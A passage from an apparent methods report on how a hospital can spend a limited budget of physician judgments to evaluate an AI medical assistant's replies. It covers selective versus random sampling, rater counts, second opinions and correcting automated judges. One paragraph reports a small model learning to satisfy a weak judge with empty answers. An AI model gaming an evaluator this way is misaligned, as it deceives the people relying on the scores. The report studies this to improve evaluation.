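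This weighting is sensible for improving average performance but risky for safety. A patient with a rare combination of diseases also looks unusual, and so does a reply with a rare and dangerous mistake. The hospital needs another way to find such replies if it uses this weighting.

### Random draws, severity weights and rare harms

If the physicians judge only replies with a predicted failure chance near 50%, about half will fail, even if the failure rate across all 20,000 is 23%. Analysts can correct for this only if every reply had a known, nonzero chance of selection, and a rule that always takes the highest scores gives most replies no chance.

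The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for randomly selected cases. With 120 random judgments and a true failure rate of 23%, the hospital's estimate would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. The hospital can also use these judgments to train the classifier, because the estimate measures the AI system's failure rate, not the classifier's accuracy. They would then no longer be a fair test of the classifier, because it was trained on them.

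Random draws are also the most dependable protection against Case C. If the committee is confidently wrong about 5% of replies, 120 random draws should include about six of them. The organiser can look for what those six have in common, then search the pool for similar replies. A sample of this size will usually miss shared errors that affect only one reply in a thousand.

Entropy and BALD also ignore the consequences of a mistake. A reply about a skin cream and a reply about chest pain get the same score if the predictions are the same. Houlsby and colleagues describe methods that choose cases to reduce the expected cost of errors, but these require heavy computation. A simpler rule ranks replies by expected harm,

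$$s\,(1-p),$$

where $s$ is the severity of a mistake. Suppose a bad reply about chest pain is 20 times as harmful as a bad reply about a skin cream. If the classifier gives the chest pain reply a 95% chance of meeting the standard, its expected harm is $20\times0.05=1$. A skin cream reply at 50% scores only 0.5, so the chest pain reply goes first.

This rule could catch a shared error like Case C, where the committee was 95% confident and wrong. Multiplying the BALD score by severity wouldn't help, because a score of zero stays zero even with a severity weight of 20. However, physicians will pass most of the high-confidence replies they check. If the predictions are right, 19 of every 20 chest pain replies at 95% confidence are fine. Physicians can limit the extra work by setting severity weights for types of question instead of individual replies.

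For very rare harms, a targeted search may find more cases than either rule. Zaher and colleagues study how to find members of a rare category in a large collection, starting from one example that belongs to it and five that don't. Uncertainty sampling works badly because almost nothing near the boundary belongs to the category. Choosing the most likely members finds more, but many are near-duplicates of the first example.

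Their rule combines the two. If $f$ is the estimated probability that a case belongs to the rare category, the score is

$$\begin{cases}1-|0.5-f| & \text{if } f\ge 0.5\\ f & \text{if } f<0.5.\end{cases}$$

A case with a 55% chance of belonging scores 0.95, one at 90% scores 0.6 and one at 45% scores 0.45. The search therefore starts with doubtful cases that probably belong, then moves to the obvious ones, and finally to those that probably don't belong. In tests on images of plants and other objects, it found a wider variety of examples than the standard rules.

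The hospital could start from a dangerous reply in an incident report and have a physician judge ten candidates at a time. Zaher and colleagues ran up to 25 rounds, which would take 250 judgments, over a third of the budget. Ten rounds may be more realistic, stopping early if several find nothing. The classifier in this search looks for a particular kind of harm, so it can find replies the main committee is confident about. It can't find a kind of harm nobody has seen yet, so the hospital should still read its random sample and follow up patients' complaints.

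## Whether selected cases beat random ones

If the hospital sets aside 120 of its 720 judgments for a random sample, a selection rule could choose which replies get the other 600. The rule is worth using only if a model learns more from 600 selected replies than from 600 random ones. Researchers have made this comparison with other kinds of data, and the results from 2025 and 2026 conflict.

Melikidze and colleagues got much larger improvements from selected preference pairs than from random ones, and Zhao and Jun found a consistent advantage for selection with human labels. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on labels from online workers, and none was consistently best. In medicine, *ActiveHAI*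 (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found small gains using the recorded judgments of two doctors.

| Study | What they trained | Cases | Source of labels | Selected against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 60,000 prompts, answers from 30 models | Language model | Average benchmark gain of 12 to 13 points against 4.6 |
| Zhao and Jun | Small reward model on top of a fixed language model | Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations | People | Consistently more accurate |
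| Oh and colleagues | Four language models, up to 7 billion parameters | Answers from the model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 models | 49.0% against 54.7% win rate for the largest model, with GPT-5 as judge |
| Totakura and colleagues | Text classifier | News, consumer complaints, film plots | 9 or 10 online workers per dataset | No consistent winner |
| Zhao and colleagues (ActiveHAI) | Network that models one doctor's errors | Retinal photographs, colon slides | One ophthalmologist, one pathologist | 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate |

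### A sixth of the labels

The largest saving comes from Melikidze and colleagues. Their language model did better after training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps in quality than after training on 60,000 random pairs. But other ways of selecting pairs did worse than random choice. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

| How they chose the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
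|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging every answer | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The last row counts against the claim that selection saves labels. Instead of having the answers judged, the researchers assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters had written a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. Training on these pairs produced the best fine-tuned model. But the same pairs produced a poor reward model, so they can't replace judgments if the hospital wants a model that can grade replies.

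The saving was also much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set of 60,000. That saves a third of the labels instead of five-sixths.

The fine-tuned model's gains were uneven too. About two-thirds of the largest-gap rule's advantage over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The rule did no better than random choice on a test of following precise instructions. A higher score from a language-model judge doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives safer medical advice.

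Zhao and Jun provide better evidence about human judgments, because people had labelled the conversations they used. They trained only a small reward model on top of a fixed language model, which a hospital could afford. They collected 50 labels per round and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule, which favours pairs whose order is still in doubt, beat random choice and four other methods on new pairs. They show the advantage as accuracy curves and don't state a percentage of labels saved.

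Which of the older methods did best depended on how many questions could be asked. D-optimal design, which spreads the questions to narrow the overall uncertainty, did well early but then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually performed almost as well as the new rule.

Zhao and Jun also had each reward model choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts. Two automated judges gave higher average scores to the answers chosen with the new rule, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

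Uncertainty sampling did far worse than random choice in an artificial test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all shared one unfamiliar feature, and the method kept selecting them while yielding little information about the rest.

### Random pairs that did as well

Oh and colleagues studied online training, in which the model writes new answers as it learns. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the model updates on the result. They first selected the prompts the model was least certain about, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the model's own estimates of reward. They measured success by win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before preference training.

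With GPT-5 as the judge, random pairs produced a win rate of 54.7% and selected pairs 49.0%, so selection did not improve the model. The gap was wider in one harmlessness test, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones. Selection did better than random choice in some other settings, but not consistently.

Selection did seem to protect a fragile model from collapse, in which a model learns to satisfy a weak judge while losing its other abilities. In one example, the average length of answers from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the judge still preferred its empty answers more than 70% of the time. In harmlessness training on random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general tests with one judge and 12.4 with another. It lost almost nothing when trained on selected pairs with the same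 judges.

Each of these averages comes from only three runs. One run that lost 28 points and two that lost nothing would give almost the same average and spread as the 9.6-point loss. Selection gave no clear protection on general instructions. Random and selected pairs each led to average losses of more than nine points in three of nine settings. A hospital worried about collapse would do better to test the model's general abilities during training and stop if they fall.

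### Labels from workers and doctors

Totakura and colleagues paid online workers to sort 3,000 texts from each of three datasets, whereas earlier experiments typically simulated labellers who make mistakes. The workers averaged 74% accuracy on news articles, 79% on consumer complaints and 56% on film plots, and they could decline to answer. Each classifier started with 500 correct labels and received more over ten rounds, with labels from more accurate workers costing more.

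Entropy selection did poorly on the news articles, especially with larger budgets. On the complaints, the researchers write that every method beat random choice, but their significance test shows no detectable difference between entropy selection and random choice (p = 0.47).

One reason may be that the cases that confused the classifier were also somewhat harder for people to label, so the same money bought fewer correct labels. About 71% of randomly chosen news articles got a correct label, compared with 66% of those selected by entropy. The figures were 72% and 67% for complaints, and 57% and 50% for film plots.

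Buying fewer but better labels sometimes worked. On film plots, the method that produced the best classifier paid several workers to label the same text, so it covered only about four texts per round and got three right. The method that produced the worst classifier chose one worker for each of about 28 texts and got 13 right.

Results differed with simulated labellers. When Totakura and colleagues replaced the workers with ten simple models on the news articles, most methods stopped improving or got worse as the number of labels grew. These models were trained on the same 500 texts as the classifier, so their labels probably added little new information. A physician knows things that aren't in the classifier's training data, so experiments with model labels are unreliable evidence for or against these methods. A smaller test, on 1,000 sentences from biomedical papers, each labelled by five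 people, gave results broadly similar to those from the online workers.

ActiveHAI is closer to the hospital's situation but has a different purpose. It combines a doctor's diagnosis with an AI system's, which requires learning what kinds of mistakes the doctor makes. The cases it chooses for the doctor to judge are therefore ones whose correct diagnosis is already known. In expert elicitation, such cases are called seed questions.

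Suppose an ophthalmologist calls an eye disease moderate, and her record suggests a 60% chance that it is moderate and a 40% chance that it is mild. The AI system gives a 30% chance of moderate disease and 70% of mild. Zhao and colleagues multiply the two sets of probabilities and rescale the results to total 100%, which gives a 61% chance that the disease is mild. The calculation assumes that the doctor and the AI system make independent errors.

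The ophthalmologist alone was right on 51.8% of photographs and the AI system on 48.9%. Combining them raised accuracy to about 60% after the doctor had judged eight photographs of each grade, whether the researchers chose the photographs or drew them at random:

| Photographs judged per grade | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| 6 | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 59.8% |

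Four selected photographs per grade did about as well as six random ones. With five grades, selection saved roughly ten judgments, or 50 minutes at the hospital's pace. For the pathologist, selection beat random choice by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The results varied by several points from run to run, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

The rule also selected cases of moderate uncertainty, because the most ambiguous cases gave worse results. Zhao and colleagues chose the range separately for each dataset. If they used the test results to choose it, even these small gains are overstated.

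### Why the results differ

It is surprising that Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues reached opposite conclusions, because both favoured pairs with a large gap in reward. The explanation may lie in who estimated the gap. Both groups used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

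$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability from a fixed copy made before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that each labelled pair pulls on the model with a strength proportional to one minus the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these rewards, gives to the answer the judge preferred.

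At the start of training, the model and the fixed copy are identical, so every reward is zero and a rule based on these gaps can't distinguish between pairs. Later, the rule picks pairs that the model already separates widely. For a pair with a gap of 3, the strength is only 0.05 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.95 if the judge disagrees, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. Oh and colleagues' rule therefore helps most when the model is confidently wrong.

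Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gaps with separate networks, so a pair could have a large predicted gap and still be new to the language model. This probably explains part of the conflict, though neither group tested it.

Whether selection beats random choice also depends on the pool of answers. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's, while Oh and colleagues had only answers from the model in training. They argue that such a pool is so informative that random choice works well. That pool probably also contains fewer large differences in quality that a selection rule could use.

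Guo and colleagues measured those differences for each prompt. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, the preference variance across $n$ answers is

$$\text{PVar}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij}-\frac12\right)^2.$$

Three answers with rewards of 2, 1.5 and −1 give a variance of 0.133. Rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1 give only 0.001, because every comparison is nearly a coin toss. The researchers prove that the size of a prompt's update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the variance computed with the model's own rewards. A prompt with almost no variance can therefore teach the model little. High variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one, and a large update may not be useful.

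In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on prompts with high variance worked better than training on random ones. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than the full set. Guo and colleagues describe the dataset's labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues say a language model judged the dataset. The answers used to measure variance came from a single model, so selection doesn't seem to need answers from 30 models. A separate reward model estimated the gaps between answers, as in Melikidze and colleagues' work.

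A model that already does well has little to gain from any selection rule. On the news articles, Totakura and colleagues' classifier barely improved over ten rounds when it started with 500 correct labels, but its accuracy rose steadily when it started with 50 or 100. The hospital's classifier will have few marks at first, which favours selection, but its estimates of uncertainty will also be least reliable then.

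Selection should help more when the important errors are rare. If 23% of replies fail, 600 random judgments will include about 138 failures, which gives a classifier plenty to learn from. If only 0.5% are dangerous, the same number will include about three. If a selection rule made dangerous replies ten times as common among those the physicians read, they would find about 30. None of the five comparisons tested selection for rare errors, and Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of photographs for each grade of disease. The case for targeted search is strong in principle, but the evidence comes from tasks such as finding rare plants in image collections.

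### Computing time and physicians' time

Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time selection takes. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took without. They conclude that the extra time would be hard to justify even if selection brought a marginal gain.

When physicians label the cases, 20 times the computing time may cost very little. If a graphics processor rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds per selection cycle cost 19 cents, while a five-minute judgment costs $10 at the radiology rate of $120 an hour. Even if each of the 625 training steps needed its own cycle, selection would add about 30 hours of computing, or $120, and saving 12 judgments would cover that.

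The conclusion reverses when labels are cheap. If a language model charges one cent per judgment, $120 buys 12,000 labels, more than the 10,000 pairs in each of the training sets that Oh and colleagues used. A developer would then do better to label more pairs at random than to choose them carefully. Selection brings no gain with GPT-5 as the judge, so even spending 19 cents on it is a waste.

Slow selection can still use up physicians' time if they have to wait for it. In the experiments of Totakura and colleagues, selecting a batch by entropy took less than 20 seconds, but the slowest method averaged 37 minutes on one dataset. Six physicians waiting that long would lose enough time for about 45 judgments. The hospital can avoid this by preparing each batch between sessions.

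Harder cases are a more serious cost. If selection replaces $n_r$ random judgments of $t_r$ minutes each with $n_s$ selected judgments of $t_s$ minutes each, it saves physicians' time only when

$$n_s t_s < n_r t_r.$$

If an expert takes eight minutes to judge a selected reply and five to judge a random one, selection saves time only if it cuts the number of judgments by more than 37.5%. The five-sixths reduction for fine-tuned models would be more than enough. The one-third reduction for reward models would not be enough, and neither would the drop from 30 photographs to 20 for the ophthalmologist.

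The hospital can measure the extra reading time early by timing the first batch of selected replies against a random one. The benefit will be harder to measure. If the hospital kept its 120 random judgments out of training and used them to test a classifier that was right 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, too wide to detect a gain of one or two. For ordinary replies, it should therefore choose a simple rule that adds little reading time, and save more elaborate searches for rare and dangerous errors.

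## How many specialists should judge each case

The best number of physicians to judge each reply depends mostly on whether the hospital wants to assess the AI system as a whole or each individual reply.

### One judgment per case for an average

Suppose the hospital draws $N$ replies at random, has $K$ physicians judge each, and averages the marks to estimate the system's pass rate. The average is uncertain for two reasons. Replies differ in quality, so another random draw would give a different result. This is the between-case variance, $\sigma_b^2$. Physicians also differ over the same reply, which is the within-case variance, $\sigma_w^2$. Averaging $K$ marks on a reply divides the second variance by $K$, and averaging over $N$ replies divides both by $N$:

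$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

If the total $T=NK$ is fixed, the second term is $\sigma_w^2/T$ however the hospital divides its judgments. The first term is $K\sigma_b^2/T$, which grows with $K$. One judgment per reply is therefore best, no matter how much physicians disagree. Judging a new reply averages out physicians' errors as well as judging the same reply twice does, and it also adds a reply to the sample.

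In HealthBench the within-case variance was about 0.11, which leaves about 0.07 between cases. With those values, 720 judgments give these margins of error:

| Physicians per reply | Replies | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 360 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 240 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 120 | 5.3 |

### Cases that cost something to prepare

The result changes if each case costs $a$ to prepare and each judgment costs $b$. A budget $C$ then covers $N=C/(a+bK)$ cases, and the variance becomes

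$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(a+bK).$$

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on $K$: $b\sigma_b^2K$, which rises with it, and $a\sigma_w^2/K$, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

A short reply might take half a minute to anonymise and five minutes to judge. The formula gives 0.4, so the hospital should use one physician per reply. A long patient record might take a physician half an hour to condense before anyone can judge the AI system's advice. The formula then gives 3.1. With three physicians per record, the 60 hours cover 80 records and the margin of error is 7.2 points. With one physician per record, the same hours cover 102 records, but the margin is 8.2 points. The exact number hardly matters, since two physicians per record would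 give a margin of 7.3 points and six would give 7.5.

At these variances, a second judgment is worth collecting once preparation takes a little over six minutes of physician time. Only work that the physicians share counts as preparation. If each of them has to read the whole record, the reading time belongs in $b$, and one physician per record is best again.

### The number of different physicians

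The formula assumes that errors are independent from one mark to the next, but a lenient physician tends to be lenient in all their marks. If $R$ physicians share the work equally and their general leniency has variance $\sigma_p^2$, this adds $\sigma_p^2/R$ to the variance of the average. The leniency variance was only 0.0043 in HealthBench, yet with six physicians it would raise the margin of error for 720 single judgments from 3.1 to 6.1 points. However many replies the six physicians judged, the margin would not fall below 5.2 points. This matters if the hospital wants to know what physicians in general would think, but not if it only wants to apply its own six physicians' standard.

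The remedy is to use more specialists in total (a larger $R$), which doesn't require having more of them judge each case (a larger $K$). The hospital can have one physician judge each reply and still use all six by giving each physician a different random set of 120 replies.

Leniency matters less when the hospital compares two AI systems, provided the same physician judges both systems' replies to a question. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They drew subsets of the ratings to simulate smaller studies, then measured how often a repeat study put every pair of translation systems in the same order as the first, counting only pairs that differed significantly in the first study. For English to German, this happened about twice as often when one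 translator rated all the systems' versions of a document. With the same total number of ratings, rating each item once also gave more stable rankings than rating each item twice on half as many documents.

The raters were experts at a familiar task, which makes the study more relevant to physicians than most studies. However, the researchers had only three ratings per item to draw from, and they measured whether rankings repeated, not whether they were correct.

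Pairing the replies doesn't remove a physician's preference for one system's style. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much such preferences can affect a comparison. Three people rated how well eight language models had expressed 290 sentences in emojis. A conventional test found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models significant. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none was significant. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases.

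They measured the reliability of the ranking as the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects real differences:

$$G=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{R}+\dfrac{\sigma_{sc}^2}{N}+\dfrac{\sigma_{scr}^2}{NR}}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, $\sigma_{sr}^2$ comes from raters favouring different systems, $\sigma_{sc}^2$ comes from systems doing better on different cases, and $\sigma_{scr}^2$ is the remainder. Only more raters can shrink the $\sigma_{sr}^2$ term. The study's reliability was 0.34, and with three raters it could not have reached the usual target of 0.8, however many sentences they judged. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that reaching it would take 27 raters. Even 27 may be too few, because the data are consistent with no real differences between the models.

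Emoji ratings are an extreme case because the raters' agreement was close to zero, but the same limit applies to physicians. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also finds it in tests graded by language models, and puts the smallest difference a test can reliably detect at about $1.96\sqrt{2v}$, where $v$ is the error variance of one system's average. If physicians' preferences typically shifted their pass rates for a given system by 5 points, six physicians could detect a difference of 5.7 points at best, and three could detect a difference of 8 points, no matter how many replies they read.

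### Why studies recommend such different numbers

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology argue for many more raters per case. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels. For each item, the simulator generated $K$ ratings from a human panel, $K$ answers from a system that matched the panel, and $K$ from a worse system whose answers were 30% noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to show which system was better.

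They scored the systems in several ways. One compared the majority answers of the system and the panel. Another, total variation, compared the full spread, meaning the share of answers in each category. The table shows the smallest sufficient total and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total:

| Labels | Majority: total | Majority: per item | Spread: total | Spread: per item |
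|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Estimating a spread takes many ratings, because a single rating can only show 0% or 100% for each answer. When systems are compared by their majority answers, a large $K$ can even hide the difference between them. If a system is right 70% of the time on an item, the majority of its 100 answers will almost certainly be right, and so will a better system's.

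In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. They still recommend more items when only the majority answer matters.

A hospital should be cautious about the largest numbers of ratings per item. In the last row, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. One tweet can be enough only because the simulated system has the same share of noise on every item. A real system may answer well about colds and badly about drug interactions, so one reply would reveal little. A larger $K$ also gave the simulation more answers from each system, which in practice would take no specialist time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't collect new ratings to check their results.

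An earlier study with simulated data, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item when it scored systems by their average error. That is 25,000 ratings, or about 35 times the hospital's budget.

Both studies treated the ratings of different items as unrelated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They took chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety and resampled the ratings, either drawing new raters for each conversation or keeping the same raters throughout. Keeping the same raters raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 when they compared shares of answers. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the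 best number rose from 9 to 20. The total number of ratings needed to compare majority answers on those comments rose from 500 to 2,500, although one rating per comment remained best.

In the chatbot data, the same people rated every conversation, so $K$ is also the total number of raters. That comparison therefore can't show whether the benefit came from more opinions on each conversation or from more people overall. A hospital can get the benefit of more people while still having only one physician judge each case, by dividing the cases among more physicians.

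In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (October 2026), Wen, Zhang and Tan reported results that favour spreading labels thinly. They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn, and predicted the labels on the next turn from those on the current one. With budgets of 0.5 to 2.5 labels per turn, they compared an even spread with giving some turns three labels and the rest none. The even spread gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of budget and dataset, and the difference was statistically clear in 14.

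This comparison is somewhat unfair to concentrated labelling, because the test included the turns that got no labels. Most of the hospital's 20,000 replies will have no judgment under any plan. In a separate experiment that is more useful here, Wen and colleagues predicted one person's label from other people's labels on the same turn. A second label improved the predictions, but much less than the first did. In one collection, the first label raised the typical probability given to the correct prediction by 79%, and the second raised it by another 25%. In the collection with the smallest gains, the figures were 20% and 7%.

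The recommendations differ mainly because the studies had different goals. Riley and colleagues wanted a stable ranking, so they benefited from more documents. *Forest vs Tree* recommends dozens of raters to reproduce the division of opinion on each item. The hospital's six physicians can give only a rough estimate of the share of physicians who would object to a particular reply, but one physician per reply is enough to estimate the overall pass rate.

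There is less evidence about how many labels each training case needs. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) allows only one per case because collecting several is impractical when medical or legal specialists do the work. The paper leaves multiple labels to future research, so it doesn't show whether one is enough. Totakura and colleagues trained their best classifier of film plots on several labels per text, so one label may be too few when individual labels are often wrong.

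### Agreement and decisions about single patients

If only one physician judges each reply, the hospital can't tell how often physicians disagree. To measure this, it could have a second physician judge 100 of the replies. If the two disagreed on 22, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Scoring physicians against one another requires more replies that they have judged in common, and models that estimate each rater's errors work best with at least three raters per case.

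Decisions about single patients also need more opinions, because an error about one patient doesn't cancel an error about another. If $\rho_1$ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same case, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $K$ scores:

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses this formula to set the number of raters. A reliability of at least 0.75 requires $3(1-\rho_1)/\rho_1$ raters, rounded up. At HealthBench's level of agreement, about 0.39, each reply would need five physicians, so the hospital could cover only 144 replies. At the 0.61 that physicians reached on German clinical questions, two would be enough. If clearer criteria raised agreement that much, they could save more than half of the judgments.

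### Second opinions where they can change the decision

The hospital can collect more judgments for some replies than for others. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with two experts and adds more only until the verdict is sufficiently certain. The method estimates each expert's accuracy from earlier cases and uses it to calculate the probability that the current verdict is right.

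Suppose every physician is right 80% of the time and errors are independent. If the first two agree, their verdict has a 94% chance of being right. If they disagree, each verdict has a 50% chance. With a threshold of 90%, the hospital keeps asking until one verdict leads by two votes or all six physicians have judged the reply. This takes 2.8 judgments per reply on average and gives the right verdict about 93% of the time. Having three physicians judge every reply would give the right verdict 90% of the time.

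On a set of tweets about the weather, Bary and colleagues reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 labels per tweet instead of 12. Their tests used online workers and, for images of brain tumours, six neural networks, but no physicians. The savings were smaller when the number of labels was close to one or to the size of the panel, and a panel of six leaves little room between the two. On the tumour images, the best method was to always ask the most trusted experts first, but this gave them most of the work. The hospital can't do that if each physician has only ten hours.

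The hospital can save more by starting with one physician and asking for a second opinion only when the first is unsure or a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose physicians flag 20% of replies, the second physician disagrees with the first on 40% of those, and a third judges each disagreement. Each reply then takes 1.28 judgments on average, so the budget covers about 560 replies. Using two physicians on every reply, and a third for the 22% on which they disagree, would cover only 324.

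Medicine already has rules of this kind. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compares ten such rules for skin biopsies. Some depend on the first diagnosis or on whether the pathologist wants a second opinion, and others depend on the pathologists' training. When two pathologists disagree, a third reads the slide, and the majority diagnosis stands, or the middle one if all three differ.

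A second opinion is worth getting only if it could change what the hospital does. Suppose 77% of replies are good and physicians are right 80% of the time. If the first physician passes a reply, it has a 7% chance of being bad, and if the physician fails it, the chance is 54%. If a second physician disagrees, the chance returns to 23% in both cases.

For a reply about a skin cream, releasing a bad reply might be no worse than blocking a good one, so the hospital would block only replies that are more likely bad than good. A second opinion could get a failed reply released but wouldn't change the decision on a passed one. For a reply about chest pain, the hospital might apply the earlier five-to-one weighting and block anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. A failed reply would stay blocked whatever the second physician thought, so the second opinion should go to the passed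 replies. Out of 100 passed replies, the second physician would catch about 6 bad ones but also block 19 good ones, which is a modest net gain at five to one.

A second physician who reviews only the replies the first flagged as doubtful will miss the first physician's confident mistakes. The second physician should therefore also judge a random sample of the unflagged replies, perhaps 50. If the two disagree on those about as often as on the flagged ones, the flags don't identify the doubtful cases, and the hospital should stop relying on them.

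Selective second opinions also distort the measured failure rate. In the example, 23% of replies are bad, but the first physician would fail 34% because some of those verdicts are wrong. If a second physician checks only the failed replies and the hospital counts a failure only when both agree, the measured rate drops to 18%. A hospital that compares two systems should use the same rule for both, or compare only the first physicians' marks.

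## Using automated judges for most cases and specialists for correction

Even with one physician per reply, 720 judgments would cover only 720 of the hospital's 20,000 replies. An automated judge working at the speed of the one in *JHealthBench-L* could grade them all in about 50 hours. The judge's mistakes would affect the average score, but physicians can measure those mistakes on a small sample of replies and correct the average for them.

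### Correcting the judge's average

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every reply, and physicians grade a random sample without seeing the judge's marks. The analyst then adds the average difference between the two on that sample to the judge's overall average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(H_j-G_j)$$

Here $G_i$ is 1 if the judge fails reply $i$ and 0 if the judge passes it, $H_j$ is the physician's mark for reply $j$ on the same scale, $N$ is the total number of replies, and $S$ is the random sample of $n$ replies.

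Suppose the judge fails 8% of the 20,000 replies. Physicians then grade a random sample of 200 of the 20,000, failing six that the judge passed and passing two that it failed. The judge therefore undercounted failures by a net four in 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 10%.

When the sample is a small part of the pool, the variance of this estimate is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(H-G)}{n}.$$

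Without the judge, 200 physician marks and a failure rate of 10% give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.09/200}$, or 2.1 points. The judge's error in this example has a variance of about 0.04, so the second term gives $\sqrt{0.04/200}$, or 1.4 points. The first term adds almost nothing because it is divided by 20,000. To reach 1.4 points without the judge, physicians would have to mark 450 replies, which would take them another 21 hours.

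The judge in this example is very good, since it disagrees with physicians on only 4% of replies. If it disagreed on 10%, the error variance would be about 0.10, and the corrected estimate would be slightly worse than the physicians' marks alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's marks by a constant $\lambda$, which the analyst sets close to zero if the judge is poor. With the best $\lambda$, and ignoring the small first term, the $n$ physician marks are worth

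$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the physicians'. In the example $\rho$ is 0.76, and 200 marks are worth about 480. At a correlation of 0.4, they are worth only 238.

The lower figure may be more realistic for AI replies. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa a little under 0.4). A better judge would help only up to a point, because no judge can predict which physician will mark a reply. Disagreement between physicians over the same case accounted for about 0.11 of the 0.18 total variance in HealthBench. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of physicians would pass each reply could therefore make 200 marks as informative as about 330 at most, though clearer criteria would raise that limit.

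### Sampling where the judge is likely to be wrong

A random sample spends most of the physicians' time confirming marks that the judge got right. Active statistical inference, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès developed, gives doubtful replies a higher chance of selection and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If reply $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of going to a physician, and $\xi_i$ is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

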